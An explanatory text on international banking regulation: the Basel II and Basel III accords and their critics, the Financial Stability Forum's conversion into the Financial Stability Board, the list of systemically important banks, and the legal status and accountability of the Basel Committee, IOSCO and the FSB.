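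Young (2012) concluded in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, using archives and interviews with participants, that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee but did not always influence it. When they did, they sometimes made a rule stricter. This can happen because a bank may want a tougher requirement for a business in which its rivals are stronger.

Young's work rules out the simplest charge, that the banks dictated the accord. The Committee is still open to criticism for the changes Lall describes, some of which were large enough to matter even if the industry lost most of its other campaigns. Lall (2015) later analysed Basel II and Basel III as battles between large international banks, smaller regional lenders and banks from emerging markets, which is closer to Young's picture of a divided industry.

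### Too complex to monitor, or too new to blame

Daniel Tarullo, a law professor who joined the Federal Reserve's board in 2009, argued in *Banking on Basel* (2008) that the accord was too complex to monitor. A supervisor had to judge whether a bank's model was sound, and foreign supervisors had to trust that judgement without seeing most of the evidence. McNamara and colleagues note that the text had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to 347. The larger difficulty was that how the rule worked in practice now depended largely on each bank's software.

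Basel II worsened the weakness Verdier saw in regulator networks. Under the old accord, an outsider who knew what kinds of assets a bank owned could roughly recalculate its capital ratio and notice if a country was favouring its banks. Under Basel II, a generous supervisor could approve optimistic estimates and still comply with the text. QIS-4 supports Tarullo, since American banks disagreed about the risk of identical loans even without rivalry between national supervisors. The BIS acknowledges that many people lost faith in reported ratios at the height of the crisis, and that the Committee's own later studies found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated them.

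Defenders of Basel II reply that it was barely in force. European banks began to apply it only in 2007, and American banks had not yet done so when Lall wrote in 2009. The Committee's chairman, Nout Wellink, claimed the world would have been different if countries had implemented it.

Lall answers that banks prepared for the rules years in advance. Some ran the old and new calculations side by side from 2005, and a senior investment banker told Lall that his firm had studied the consequences from the day of publication. Between 2004 and March 2008, mortgages on American banks' books grew from 20% to 26% of national output. Mortgage securities grew even faster, and Lall thinks banks were accumulating assets that would soon need less capital under the new rules.

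The timing fits, but low interest rates and rising house prices also encouraged mortgage lending, and the 1988 accord already rewarded securitization. American banks that bought these assets still had to meet the old requirements. Basel II therefore probably did little to cause the American part of the crisis. Wellink's claim is still hard to accept, because in the American trial Basel II cut capital requirements most for home loans, where the trouble started. Its stronger supervisory review might have caught some of the danger, but Northern Rock's supervisor approved the bank's model a few months before the run.

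In *Banking Crisis*, a House of Commons committee wrote that the Basel rules had arguably made things worse "by distracting the attention of leading experts". Supervisors spent nearly six years refining how to measure risk while banks were becoming more dependent on short-term borrowing.

### The countries outside

When the Committee wrote Basel II, its members came from the G10 countries, Luxembourg and Spain. About 100 countries had adopted its previous accord, and most of them had no vote on the replacement. Some emerging markets had seats on a liaison group, but only the European Commission and the European Central Bank could observe the Committee itself.

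Countries outside the Basel Committee had specific complaints. India's central bank warned in 2001 that banks in emerging markets would not qualify to use their own models and would face a "significant increase" in capital requirements. China's central bank thought the proposals mainly served large, complex banks from the G10. Another concern was that if loans to companies and governments with low ratings required more capital, banks would charge these borrowers more or lend them less, and many of them were in developing countries. When five large emerging markets objected at a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

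The crisis made this arrangement difficult to defend, because the excluded countries had followed rules set by the countries where the crisis began. In March 2009, as part of a wider response by the G20 group of large economies, the Committee invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia and South Korea to join. In June it invited the remaining G20 countries, along with Hong Kong and Singapore. The two rounds raised membership from 13 jurisdictions to 27.

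The new members were therefore present when the Committee wrote Basel III. India and China could object during the drafting instead of commenting on a text that others had nearly finished. Like all members, they also agreed to apply the standards in full to their internationally active banks, and between 2012 and 2016 the peer reviews covered every member jurisdiction's capital rules. It is harder to tell how much the newcomers changed the content of Basel III, which mostly dealt with failures in American and European banking.

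The enlargement changed little for smaller and poorer countries. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) still describes standards written "behind closed doors" by regulators from the largest financial centres and adopted by governments that had no influence over them. Iran's central bank governor, for example, adopted international standards to reassure foreign banks and help Iranian banks reconnect with them. His decision was voluntary, but a country in that position cannot easily refuse rules that foreign banks expect.

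### Basel III

The Committee began to strengthen Basel II in July 2009 and issued its successor, Basel III, in December 2010. Banks now need more common equity, the most reliable kind of capital. They must also keep a buffer above the minimum, and they face limits on dividends and other payments if they use it up. Supervisors can require a further buffer during a credit boom. The largest and most interconnected banks must meet additional requirements.

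The Committee also added an international leverage ratio of 3%. A bank must now hold at least $3 million of capital against $100 million of mortgages, whatever its model shows, compared with $1.2 million in the earlier example. Northern Rock, with capital worth 2% of its assets, would have fallen short. Two new liquidity rules address the other weakness of 2007 and 2008. One requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, and the other limits their reliance on short-term funding over a longer period.

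Banks can still use their own models, but in 2017 the Committee agreed on an output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standardized methods would give. If those methods give $100 million, the bank must count at least $72.5 million, even if its models give $40 million. Countries have adopted the 2017 reforms unevenly.

Lall predicted in 2009 that large banks would defeat any serious Basel III for the same reasons they had prevailed in Basel II. Commain (2022) notes that the banks did win important concessions, but that the Committee also introduced demanding new tools that the industry had strongly opposed. After the crisis, G20 governments wanted stricter rules, and the banks could no longer settle the details with supervisors while few others were paying attention.

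## How the Financial Stability Forum became the Financial Stability Board

The Basel Committee wrote rules for banks and IOSCO wrote them for securities markets, but until 1999 no standing body brought the two together with finance ministries and the IMF. That year the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, created the Financial Stability Forum (FSF) to do this. The Forum had little influence before the financial crisis. In 2009 G20 leaders turned it into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with more members, a charter, and a promise from every member country to implement international standards.

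### The Tietmeyer report

In July 1997 Thailand ran short of foreign currency and had to let the baht fall. Investors then pulled their money out of Indonesia, South Korea and other Asian countries whose banks and companies had borrowed heavily in dollars. The IMF was supposed to detect such dangers. *Delegation to and Discretion for the Financial Stability Board and the G20* (Moschella, 2010) reports that critics accused the IMF of failing to warn governments about the risks in their policies, and that some doubted the IMF understood financial markets.

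In October 1998 the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors asked Hans Tietmeyer, the president of the Bundesbank, to recommend better arrangements. In *International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision*, Tietmeyer (1999) found that each international body watched its own part of the financial system, and none had enough information to judge the risks to the whole system.

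Supervisors also focused on the health of individual firms, which can mislead them. Suppose share prices fall and every bank sells shares to protect itself. Each decision is prudent, but together the sales push prices down further and weaken all the banks. Regulators call policies that address such effects macroprudential. Tietmeyer also wanted a way to find gaps in the standards, such as those on unsupervised investment funds that borrow heavily. He thought emerging economies should help develop standards because they would then be more committed to implementing them.

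Tietmeyer nevertheless concluded that "sweeping institutional changes are not needed". He proposed a forum small enough for a real exchange of views. Each G7 country would send three officials, one each from its finance ministry, central bank and supervisory authority. The IMF, the World Bank, the BIS and the OECD would share six seats. The Basel Committee, IOSCO, the association of insurance supervisors and two groups of central bank experts would share another eight, for a total of 35.

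This modest plan was also as much as the G7 could agree on. Karacs (1999), in *G7 tinkers with reform*, reported that France and Germany had pressed for a supranational body to coordinate action against speculators, while the United States would accept only monitoring. The ministers and governors approved Tietmeyer's plan on 20 February 1999, nine days after the date on his report. Their *Communiqué of G-7 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (1999) named Andrew Crockett, the general manager of the BIS, as chairman and promised a small secretariat in Basel.

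The Forum first met that April. Within months it admitted Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore, and Switzerland followed in 2007, but large emerging economies such as China and India stayed outside. *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board?* (Helleiner, 2010) points out that membership carried no obligations. The Forum also had no power over the standard setters. Their representatives attended its meetings, but *Governing Financial Stability* (Pagliari, 2013) says the standard setters were reluctant to give up any autonomy to it.

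### The Forum's record before 2008

In one of its first projects, the Forum chose twelve international standards that every country should adopt first, including the core principles of the Basel Committee and IOSCO. It left checking compliance to the IMF and the World Bank, which began reviewing national financial systems at about the same time. These reviews were voluntary, and a government could block publication of the results. By September 2008, 126 countries had completed or begun a review. Argentina, China, Indonesia and the United States had not, although American officials had urged emerging economies to take part.

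Some governments also practised what the political scientist Andrew Walter calls mock compliance, adopting a standard on paper but not following it. Outsiders find this hard to detect in bank supervision, where much depends on how strictly officials apply a rule.

The Forum was briefly more forceful with offshore financial centres. One of its first working groups surveyed supervisors in 30 major financial centres and 37 centres with significant offshore business. In May 2000 the Financial Stability Forum (2000) published a list of 42 offshore centres, sorted into three groups by how other supervisors perceived their quality of supervision and willingness to cooperate. The top group had eight centres, including Switzerland, Jersey, and two members of the Forum, Hong Kong and Singapore. The middle group had nine, and the bottom group had 25, including the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama.

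The Forum stressed that the list reflected impressions at one moment and did not assess whether any centre met international standards. It intended the groups to help the IMF decide which centres to examine first. Governments on the list still took their placement as a verdict. Mondaq's *Gibraltar's Reaction To FSF Classification* (2000) carried Gibraltar's protest at being placed in the middle group instead of the top one.

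By March 2005 the IMF had assessed 39 of the 42 centres, and 34 of those had published the results. The Financial Stability Forum's *FSF announces a new process to promote further improvements* (2005) declared the list "no longer operative" and credited the list and the IMF's work with prompting significant reforms. But several centres still had problems sharing information across borders, which had been foreign supervisors' original concern. The Forum kept the option of naming uncooperative centres but left most of the work to IOSCO, the IMF and national authorities.

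The Forum was least successful at its main task, spotting danger. Its members met twice a year and discussed several problems that later helped cause the crisis, including the companies that banks used to keep assets off their own books and signs of strain in the American housing market. Pagliari found that these discussions led to little. One participating central bank governor said it was "not always clear" how useful they had been. Pagliari attributes the Forum's passivity partly to the United States and other members, which wanted a place to exchange information rather than a body that acted on its own.

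### The conversion, 2007 to 2012

The Forum's membership suited the crisis that began in the summer of 2007, because the problems had spread across banking, securities markets and accounting. That October, the G7 asked the Forum to draft a plan for regulatory reform. In April 2008 it published 67 recommendations, and over the following months it gave standard setters and national regulators deadlines for carrying them out.

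G20 leaders met for the first time in Washington on 15 November 2008. Their agenda for financial regulation closely followed the Forum's plan. Their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) also said that the Forum "must expand urgently" to include more emerging economies.

The G20 leaders went further in London on 2 April 2009. In their *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009), they agreed to re-establish the Forum as the Financial Stability Board (FSB) "with a stronger institutional basis and enhanced capacity". The next day, the FSB announced in a press release that it would have a full-time secretary general, a larger secretariat and a steering committee to guide the work between meetings (Financial Stability Board, 2009). G20 countries that were not yet members could join, as could Spain and the European Commission.

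The leaders endorsed a charter in Pittsburgh on 25 September 2009, and it took effect the same day. According to the Financial Stability Board (2009), the board had started work immediately after the London summit, so it operated without a charter for more than five months. Mario Draghi, the governor of the Bank of Italy, chaired the board.

In November 2011 the leaders agreed in Cannes that the FSB should have legal personality and more financial independence, while keeping its close links with the BIS. They endorsed an amended charter in Los Cabos, Mexico, on 19 June 2012.

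### The two charters

The table compares the Financial Stability Board's charter of 2009 with the version that the Financial Stability Board (2012) adopted three years later.

| Subject | September 2009 | June 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess weaknesses in the financial system, exchange information, and review the standard setters' work jointly with them | Also coordinate the standard setters' policy work, monitor what members implement, and write standards where no other body is responsible |
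| Membership | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators, international financial institutions, and standard setters | The same, plus six regional groups in which members consult non-members |
| Governance | A plenary of all members decides by consensus; a steering committee, a chair and a secretariat at the BIS support it | The same, plus a committee on budget and resources, and a plenary vote on the budget |
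| Members' duties | Pursue financial stability, keep the financial sector open and transparent, implement international standards, and undergo peer reviews | Also take part in monitoring of what they have agreed to implement |
| Reporting | Report on members' commitments | Report periodically on how far members keep them, and on progress to the G20 |
| Legal effect | None | None |

The duty to implement standards was the largest change from the Forum, and it was already in the 2009 charter. A country that joined promised to adopt rules written by several other bodies, including some in which it had no seat. Under the second-to-last article of both versions, however, the charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations".

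The 2012 amendments mainly added ways to check on members and clearer authority to write standards. They also required a structured process for public consultation. Helleiner had criticized the first charter for naming the private sector, but not wider social groups, as a party to consult. The omission was awkward at a time when many people blamed the crisis on banks' influence over their regulators.

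Power within the FSB remained unequal. In 2009 it had 24 member countries and territories, and it gave each of them between one and three seats based on the size of its economy and financial markets. The G7 countries, Brazil, Russia, India and China had three each, or 33 of the 52 national seats. Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey each had one member authority in 2009 and two by 2018. Because the plenary decides by consensus, extra seats let a country bring more people into the discussion but don't give it more votes.

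The FSB's authority over the standard setters was also ambiguous. They must report to it on their work, but "without prejudice" to their independence. So the FSB can point out a problem that nobody has dealt with and ask the Basel Committee to take it up, but it cannot order the Committee to adopt a particular rule.

With the 2012 charter, the FSB had five of the six parts of formalization. It gained the last, legal personality, in January 2013 by registering as an association under Swiss law.

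### Why the leaders did not found a treaty organization

The leaders chose to rebuild the Forum even though it had achieved little and the crisis had begun in the countries that dominated it. Pagliari calls the outcome partly paradoxical.

The leaders probably chose to rework the Forum instead of negotiating a treaty mainly because it was faster. In November 2008 they set a first group of deadlines for 31 March 2009, and no treaty could have been ready by then. ICAO's members needed almost ten years to amend its treaty to add four council seats. The Forum already had members, a secretariat and a detailed plan, and the leaders could change all of these by announcing an agreement.

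Governments were also unlikely to agree to a treaty with real powers. The economist Barry Eichengreen proposed a World Financial Organization modeled on the World Trade Organization (WTO). Independent experts would judge whether a country met its obligations, and if it did not, other members could restrict its banks' business in their markets. This would have turned the pressure that host supervisors could apply after BCCI into a formal penalty. Helleiner doubted that governments would accept it, and the American position in 1999 suggests he was right.

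The leaders could also have given the work to the IMF, which already had a treaty, money and nearly universal membership. *Designing the Financial Stability Board* (Moschella 2013) tests whether governments delegated tasks to the FSB for practical reasons, such as getting better information and making their promises to each other more credible. The tasks they gave it fit that explanation well, but Moschella found that it doesn't easily explain the size of the membership or how much discretion the FSB received. The leaders brought in the emerging economies partly for legitimacy, since the IMF's critics also complained that rich countries had too much weight there.

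The main governments also each had something to gain. Helleiner applies David Singer's theory to the United States, where voters demanded stricter rules after the crisis but American banks would lose business if foreign rivals did not have to follow them. The Federal Reserve had faced the same problem after 1983. Emerging economies had resented earlier standards, but they had now suffered from bad regulation in America and Europe and wanted a say in correcting it. These interests explain why the governments supported a stronger body, but not why it had to be informal. The shortage of time and governments' reluctance to accept binding obligations explain that more convincingly.

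### The list of globally important banks

The FSB soon began to write policy itself. It drafted principles on bankers' pay and on lending outside the banking system, subjects that no single standard setter clearly covered. It also led the work on banks that are "too big to fail". If such a bank collapsed, it would damage so many others that a government would probably rescue it. Lenders know this and charge the bank less than its risks justify, so it has less reason to be careful.

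In November 2011 the FSB published its first list of global systemically important banks, with 29 names, and it has updated the list every year since. A bank on the list must hold extra common equity. The Basel Committee devised the method for deciding which banks qualify and how much extra equity each must hold.

The method compares each large bank with a worldwide sample on five characteristics: size, connections with other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. Suppose a bank accounts for 4% of the sample's total on size, 3% on connections, 2% each on replaceability and complexity, and 1.5% on cross-border business. Its score is the average, 2.5%. A score of at least 1.3% normally puts a bank on the list, and the surcharge rises in steps with the score.

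| Score | Extra common equity, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 1.3% to 2.3% | 1% |
| 2.3% to 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 3.3% to 4.3% | 2% |
| 4.3% to 5.3% | 2.5% |
| 5.3% to 6.3% | 3.5% |

The bank in the example is in the second step. If it has $800 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs another $12 billion of common equity on top of its ordinary requirement. If it sold enough of its business to bring its score below 2.3%, the surcharge would fall to 1% and it would need at least $4 billion less. This gives very large banks a reason to shrink. On the November 2024 list, JPMorgan Chase was the only bank with a surcharge of 2.5%, and no bank was in the highest step.

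The FSB publishes the list of banks, but it cannot require any of them to raise capital. National supervisors impose the surcharge under their own laws, and they may set stricter requirements. In 2015 the Federal Reserve decided to also calculate the surcharge for American banks by a second method and apply the higher result. It would be easy to detect a supervisor that ignored the list, because the names and percentages are public and large banks publish their capital ratios.

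### Peer reviews and non-cooperative jurisdictions

Many other standards are harder to check. An FSB peer review either examines a single country's financial regulation or compares how all members have applied a particular standard. A small group of experts from other members and international institutions questions the authorities under review and discusses their answers with them.

The first comparison, in 2010, covered the FSB's principles on pay, which were meant to stop banks from rewarding short-term profits that later turned into losses. The FSB also let firms complain if foreign rivals gained an advantage because another country applied the principles less strictly. Banks had a strong motive to look for such cases and report them, because they could lose staff to rivals with looser rules.

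In January 2010 members also promised to undergo an IMF and World Bank review every five years and publish the detailed results. By then every member country had completed or begun a review, including those that had refused before the crisis. This is the clearest sign that membership changed what governments did, although the crisis had also made it embarrassing for the United States to refuse.

The FSB moved more cautiously against countries outside its membership. In London the G20's leaders had asked it for a "toolbox of measures" to make jurisdictions adopt bank supervision standards and cooperate with foreign authorities. By early 2010 the FSB had narrowed the task to principles on cooperation and information exchange. It started with jurisdictions that were important to the financial system and followed these principles poorly. It contacted them privately and warned that it might publicly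 name those that made too little progress by the end of the year.

In November 2011 the FSB named two, Libya and Venezuela, neither of which was a major financial centre. The method was fairer than the survey of 2000, because the FSB looked at evidence and let governments respond. But most of the countries it examined had no vote in the FSB, and Helleiner warned that they would resent stronger pressure from a body that excluded them.

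### Geithner's "fourth pillar"

On 24 September 2009, the day before the leaders endorsed the charter, US Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner told reporters that the FSB was "in effect, a fourth pillar" of international economic cooperation, alongside the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO (Geithner 2009, *Press Briefing by Secretary of the Treasury Tim Geithner*). He argued that it could work without legal force because countries would watch each other once they had agreed on strict standards. A country that lowered its standards to win business would harm the rest. He gave capital requirements as an example, since everyone could see whether a country had adopted them.

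The comparison overstates the FSB's resources and authority. Pagliari notes that it lacks the staff and money of the IMF and the World Bank, and the WTO's power to produce enforceable agreements. Geithner's argument is also incomplete. Countries want their rivals to keep the rules, but Verdier argued that each gains by quietly bending them for its own banks. And capital is harder to observe than Geithner suggested. In the American trial of Basel II, banks had calculated very different capital requirements for identical loans.

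Helleiner thought the FSB might have to settle for a smaller role than its founders intended. The charter set no penalty for members that broke their promises. The plenary could review a country's membership, but because it decided by consensus, it could hardly remove a country that objected. Peer reviews at the OECD relied on a strong secretariat, which the FSB lacked. National legislatures might reject what officials had agreed in Basel, and the FSB's influence depended on whether G20 leaders stayed interested after the crisis. If these problems proved too great, he suggested, the FSB could still help national regulators share information, do research together and warn each other of danger.

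The FSB wrote more rules than this implies. By the end of 2012, according to Pagliari, it had developed more standards and recommendations than any other standard setter had during the crisis. Helleiner's doubts about enforcement have held up better, because the 2012 charter added monitoring and regular reports but still no penalties. A government that breaks its promise risks mainly embarrassment and investors' distrust.

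Implementation has since become the FSB's main concern. In October 2025 its chair, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He said the FSB would watch more closely for weaknesses in the financial system and shift from developing policy to monitoring and helping with the reforms already agreed (Financial Stability Board, 2025). The letter came with the interim report of a review of how the G20 monitors implementation and a report on the use of AI in finance. A peer review of rules for crypto-assets followed the same week. The FSB still has only a few dozen staff, so it depends on officials lent by the authorities whose promises it is checking.

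## The legal form of bodies without a treaty

No treaty created the FSB, IOSCO or the Basel Committee, so each had to find offices, staff and money in some other way. IOSCO became a legal person in 1987 and the FSB in January 2013, but the Basel Committee has never been one.

| | Basel Committee | IOSCO | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding document | Decision of the G10 governors in 1974; charter since 2013 | Its own by-laws; Quebec act of 1987, then Spanish law of 1999 | Charter of 2009; articles of association of 2013 |
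| Legal personality | None | Yes, as a non-profit association | Yes, as a Swiss association |
| Seat | The BIS in Basel | Madrid | The BIS in Basel |
| Staff | The BIS provides the secretariat, mostly officials on loan from members | IOSCO employs its own | The secretary general selects them; members lend some |
| Money | The BIS | Members' annual contributions; Spain provides the premises | The BIS, under a renewable agreement, and voluntary contributions from members |
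| Immunities | None of its own | Protected premises and some tax exemptions | None in its articles; members keep theirs |
| Who can amend the charter or by-laws | The governors and heads of supervision | Two-thirds of the members at a meeting | All members, by consensus |

### The Basel Committee

The Basel Committee had already issued three capital accords when it adopted a charter in 2013. Under section 3 of the charter, the Committee "does not possess any formal supranational authority" and relies on its members' commitments. Separately, it lacks legal personality, which limits what it can do on its own behalf.

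The Committee is not a legal person, so it cannot sign a lease, open a bank account, employ people or go to court, as a company or association can. If it wants a specialist in mortgage risk for three years, her contract has to be with the BIS or with the authority that lends her. If she needs loan data, the BIS has to buy it. To move to another city, the Committee would first have to find another host to sign the lease.

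Nobody can sue the Committee. A bank that thinks a capital standard is unlawful has to challenge the national authority that turned it into a rule. The standard has no legal effect on the bank until a national authority acts, so the bank loses less than it might seem by being unable to sue the Committee.

### IOSCO in Quebec and Spain

IOSCO was so informal in its first decade that documents from before 1987 are hard to find, according to Marcacci's *IOSCO* (2012). The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, had backed and funded the original idea of a forum for regulators in the Americas.

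IOSCO, a worldwide association of regulators, needed a firmer legal basis for its permanent secretariat in Montreal. In 1987 the legislature of the Canadian province of Quebec gave it legal existence through a private act, which is a law about one named person or body. The act recognized IOSCO as a non-profit entity that could make contracts, buy and sell property, and sue. It left governance to IOSCO's by-laws, which the members could still change without returning to the legislature.

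In May 1999 IOSCO's members chose Madrid as its new headquarters. That December the Spanish parliament gave IOSCO legal status in one provision of a long law on taxes and administration. The law treated it as a public-utility association, a category for non-profit bodies that serve the general interest. Marcacci concludes that IOSCO, despite its name, is a private organization made up mostly of public authorities, not a public international organization.

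Spain later gave IOSCO, a private body, some of the privileges of a public one. The two signed a headquarters agreement on 23 November 2011, much as a government would with a treaty organization, and the Boletín Oficial del Estado published its terms in *Aplicación provisional del Acuerdo de Sede entre el Reino de España* (2011). Spain provides the premises, and nobody may enter or search them without the secretary general's permission, subject to the constitution and Spanish law. IOSCO pays no corporation tax on its official work but is not exempt from value added tax. Foreign employees who were not already tax residents of Spain pay no tax on their IOSCO salaries. Three arbitrators can decide disputes about the agreement, and the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint any arbitrator the parties fail to name.

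The agreement does not give IOSCO the immunity from lawsuits that treaty organizations usually have. A supplier with an unpaid invoice could presumably sue IOSCO in a Spanish court. Spain can also end the agreement with six months' notice. Under the agreement, Spain bears no international responsibility for anything IOSCO does on its territory.

### The FSB as a Swiss association

Until 2013 the FSB, like the Basel Committee, had no legal personality. When the G20's leaders decided to put it on a lasting footing, they chose what the FSB calls "a gradual approach", and it became an association under Swiss law.

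Legal personality is easy to obtain in Switzerland. Under article 60 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), an association with a non-commercial purpose becomes a legal person as soon as its articles of association show that it intends to exist as a corporate body. These must be in writing and state its purpose, resources and organization. Village sports clubs and FIFA, the governing body of world football, both use this provision.

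The FSB's members approved their articles in Zurich on 28 January 2013. Under the articles of the FSB (2013), the chair and the secretary general represent the association, but they can legally commit it only with the plenary's approval. An external auditor examines the accounts. The association's creditors can claim its own assets but not those of the ministries and central banks that belong to it. Foreign governments do not give up their immunity from lawsuits by joining.

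The members deliberately kept the association's legal existence separate from its policy work. Article 10 of the articles of association leaves policy to the charter, and under article 23 of the charter, the charter creates no legal rights or obligations. If a country promises to apply the FSB's principles on bankers' pay and then does nothing, the other members cannot ask a Swiss court to enforce the promise. Although they all belong to the same Swiss association, keeping that promise is not one of the legal duties of membership. A member can also stay out of any decision that conflicts with its own laws, and it can leave at any time.

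The Basel Committee is a member of the association although it is not a legal person. Other members include the US Treasury, the IMF and the private board that writes international accounting standards. The Committee's lack of legal personality would be more of a problem if members had debts or legal duties to share.

Legal personality allowed the FSB to have its own budget, accept money from members and make contracts in its own name, but it gave the FSB no new power over its member governments.

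### The BIS as host

The Financial Stability Board still depends on the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) for much of what it needs. Its 2012 charter requires its secretariat to be at the BIS, which also hosts the Basel Committee's secretariat.

The BIS does more for the Committee than for the FSB. It provides the Committee's secretariat, and the secretary general manages the people and money allocated to it. The FSB's secretary general recruits its staff, some of them on loan from members. Under the FSB's charter, enough of the other staff should have open-ended contracts to preserve institutional knowledge when those on loan leave.

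The BIS funds the FSB under a renewable "Multi-Year Funding Agreement", a contract the FSB could not legally have entered before 2013. The agreement lets the FSB plan its spending for several years, but the two sides have to agree on a new one when it ends, and in principle the BIS could offer less. The charter gives a committee of FSB members the job of finding independent sources of money to supplement what the BIS pays.

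The BIS pays for the work but has no right to direct it. The FSB's secretary general follows the chair's instructions and, like the rest of the staff, owes a duty only to the FSB. The Basel Committee's secretary general reports to the Committee's chair.

The BIS still has some influence. One of its senior representatives sits on the panel that recommends candidates for secretary general of the Basel Committee. It also has a seat in the FSB's plenary, which approves the budget by consensus. But many of the central banks that own the BIS sit in both bodies, so a BIS manager who tried to dictate policy would confront the bank's own shareholders. Finance ministries and securities regulators own no part of the BIS, so they have more reason to care who funds the two bodies.

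The BIS can also offer legal protection, because it has a treaty. On 20 January 1930 Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy, Japan and Switzerland signed a convention in The Hague, under which Switzerland granted the bank its charter. A 1987 agreement with the Swiss government protects the BIS's premises and archives and gives it immunity from most lawsuits. The Basel Committee has no protection of its own, but it meets in a protected building and its secretariat keeps its papers there.

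### Where the officials get their authority

The officials who attend these meetings have only the powers that national law gives their agencies. A supervisor that can set capital requirements at home can promise its foreign counterparts to set them at 8%, but it cannot promise to change bankruptcy law, because only the legislature can do that. The FSB's articles provide that members take part under their own laws, which the association's decisions cannot override. Kathleen Casey, a commissioner of the SEC, said in 2010 that international bodies derive their legitimacy "only from their membership".

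Legislatures seldom ask for such promises. A 1983 American law was unusual in requiring the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to press for higher bank capital abroad. More often, regulators negotiate under their general powers, and legislators learn of the result once it is finished.

*Financial Reform's Internationalism* (Zaring, 2016) argues that when governments rely on regulators to reach international agreements, diplomats, who work for the executive, lose influence over foreign policy to independent agencies. Zaring thinks Congress has encouraged this to change the balance of power between itself and the president. If he is right, one elected branch of the American government was using the networks against another, so the networks had not simply escaped democratic control.

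All three bodies can also change their own rules without asking a legislature. Under IOSCO's by-laws, a meeting needs a majority of the voting members, and two-thirds of those present can change the by-laws. IOSCO had 128 voting members in 2018, so a meeting of 65 could have changed them with 44 votes.

Under the Basel Committee's charter, members undertake to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests" in the Committee's work. National law might not require this of their officials. An official who took the commitment literally might accept a rule that made the world's banks safer but was costly for her own country's banks. The legislature that gave her agency its powers probably expected her to put the country first, and it can change those powers, while the Committee cannot enforce the commitment.

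### Secrecy and control

Critics have long doubted that outsiders can control these bodies. People can hardly object to a decision if they do not know that officials are making it. Huib Muller, the Dutch official who drafted the Concordat and later chaired the Committee, said supervisors disliked publicity and preferred "our hidden secret world of the supervisory continent". Zaring quotes the remark on the first page of *The Globalized Governance of Finance*. The secrecy already concerned him in 1998, when he described these organizations in the title of an article as having a "twilight existence".

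Zaring nevertheless came to admire what the networks achieved. In *Legal Obligation in International Law and International Finance* (2015), he wrote that soft law was nowhere more successful than in financial regulation. In his book, he calls the transformation of financial regulation one of the great achievements of international relations in the past forty years. A closed group can produce rules that work well and still give the people affected little say.

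*Global Administrative Law* (Barr and Miller 2006), written by two American law professors while Basel II was still in dispute, is the fullest reply to the critics. It begins with the case against the Committee. The Committee's members were mostly central bankers, whom governments deliberately shield from politics. In the United States, the president influenced the Federal Reserve mainly by choosing its board. Congress could not threaten the Federal Reserve's budget, because it was funded by interest on the securities it owned. The Comptroller of the Currency, another American member, was funded by fees from the banks it examined. John LaFalce, formerly the senior Democrat on the House committee on financial services, called the Basel process "fundamentally flawed". William Isaac, a former head of the FDIC, compared it to a runaway train.

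Other critics objected to having common rules at all. If each country regulates banks in its own way, a bank can move business away from a country with wasteful rules, which gives regulators there a reason to improve them. An international agreement removes that pressure. But banks can also move business to escape necessary rules, which was one of the Committee's reasons for wanting a common minimum.

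Barr and Miller thought the Committee was still subject to control. It had begun to publish drafts and invite written comments, as American agencies must before they issue most rules. National authorities then put the standards through their own rule-making, so people who failed to persuade the Committee could try again at home. Barr and Miller conceded that the process was far from ideal but thought it could be a model for other international bodies. They also thought international standards could increase accountability in countries where a domestic elite blocks reform.

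American regulators negotiated Basel II themselves, yet they delayed it and limited its effects after running their own trial. This suggests that the national stage is more than "simply a formality", as one critic had called it.

The Committee's own consultations are less reassuring because, according to Lall, large banks had influenced Basel II long before smaller ones joined in. Public consultation comes too late to correct this if officials have already settled the main question in private.

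The rules on consultation have since become firmer. Under the Basel charter, the Committee must consult the public on every new standard. It normally allows 90 days for comments, or 45 for technical amendments, and publishes the responses unless the sender asks for confidentiality. But the charter has no legal force, so nobody could challenge the Committee in court for cutting a consultation short. In the United States, by contrast, a court can strike down a regulation if the agency ignored the required procedure.

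The Basel Committee formally answers to its members' superiors, the FSB to the G20, and IOSCO to its members. None is accountable to a parliament. After Northern Rock failed, the House of Commons Treasury Committee could criticize the British supervisor, but it had no authority over the foreign officials who had helped write the rules the bank followed.

The safeguards Barr and Miller describe are also much weaker for countries without a seat on the Basel Committee. The committee now has a consultative group in which supervisors from some of these countries can comment early on its plans, but they have no part in its decisions. Barr and Miller accept that many governments had little choice about adopting the 1988 accord, because their banks needed access to markets that required it. Such a government can consult the public on its national rule, but neither its citizens nor its regulators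 can change the standard behind it.

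## How non-binding standards take effect in national law

A Basel standard can change considerably when legislators or regulators turn it into national law. For example, Europe and the United States have dealt quite differently with the Basel Committee's 2017 output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirements by using its own models.

### The output floor, from Basel to a bank's accounts

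The Committee sought public comment on a floor in December 2014 without proposing a percentage. Its members then argued about the level for more than two years. France and Germany resisted a high floor because their banks' models gave low risk weights to many mortgages and company loans. In January 2017 the governors and heads of supervision postponed a meeting to approve the package. They approved it that December with a floor of 72.5%. Countries were to phase in the floor from 2022 to 2027, but the governors delayed both dates by a year because of the pandemic.

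In the European Union, the floor needed legislation. The European Commission proposed a law in October 2021, and the European Parliament and the member governments adopted it in 2024. The law is a regulation, so it binds banks directly in every member country. The floor started at 50% in January 2025 and rises each year until it reaches 72.5% in 2030, two years after the Committee's revised date. Legislators also softened the floor for loans to companies without a credit rating, which make up most European companies. These loans would normally have a weight of 100%, but until the end of 2032 banks may use 65% in the floor calculation if their own models show that the company is sound.

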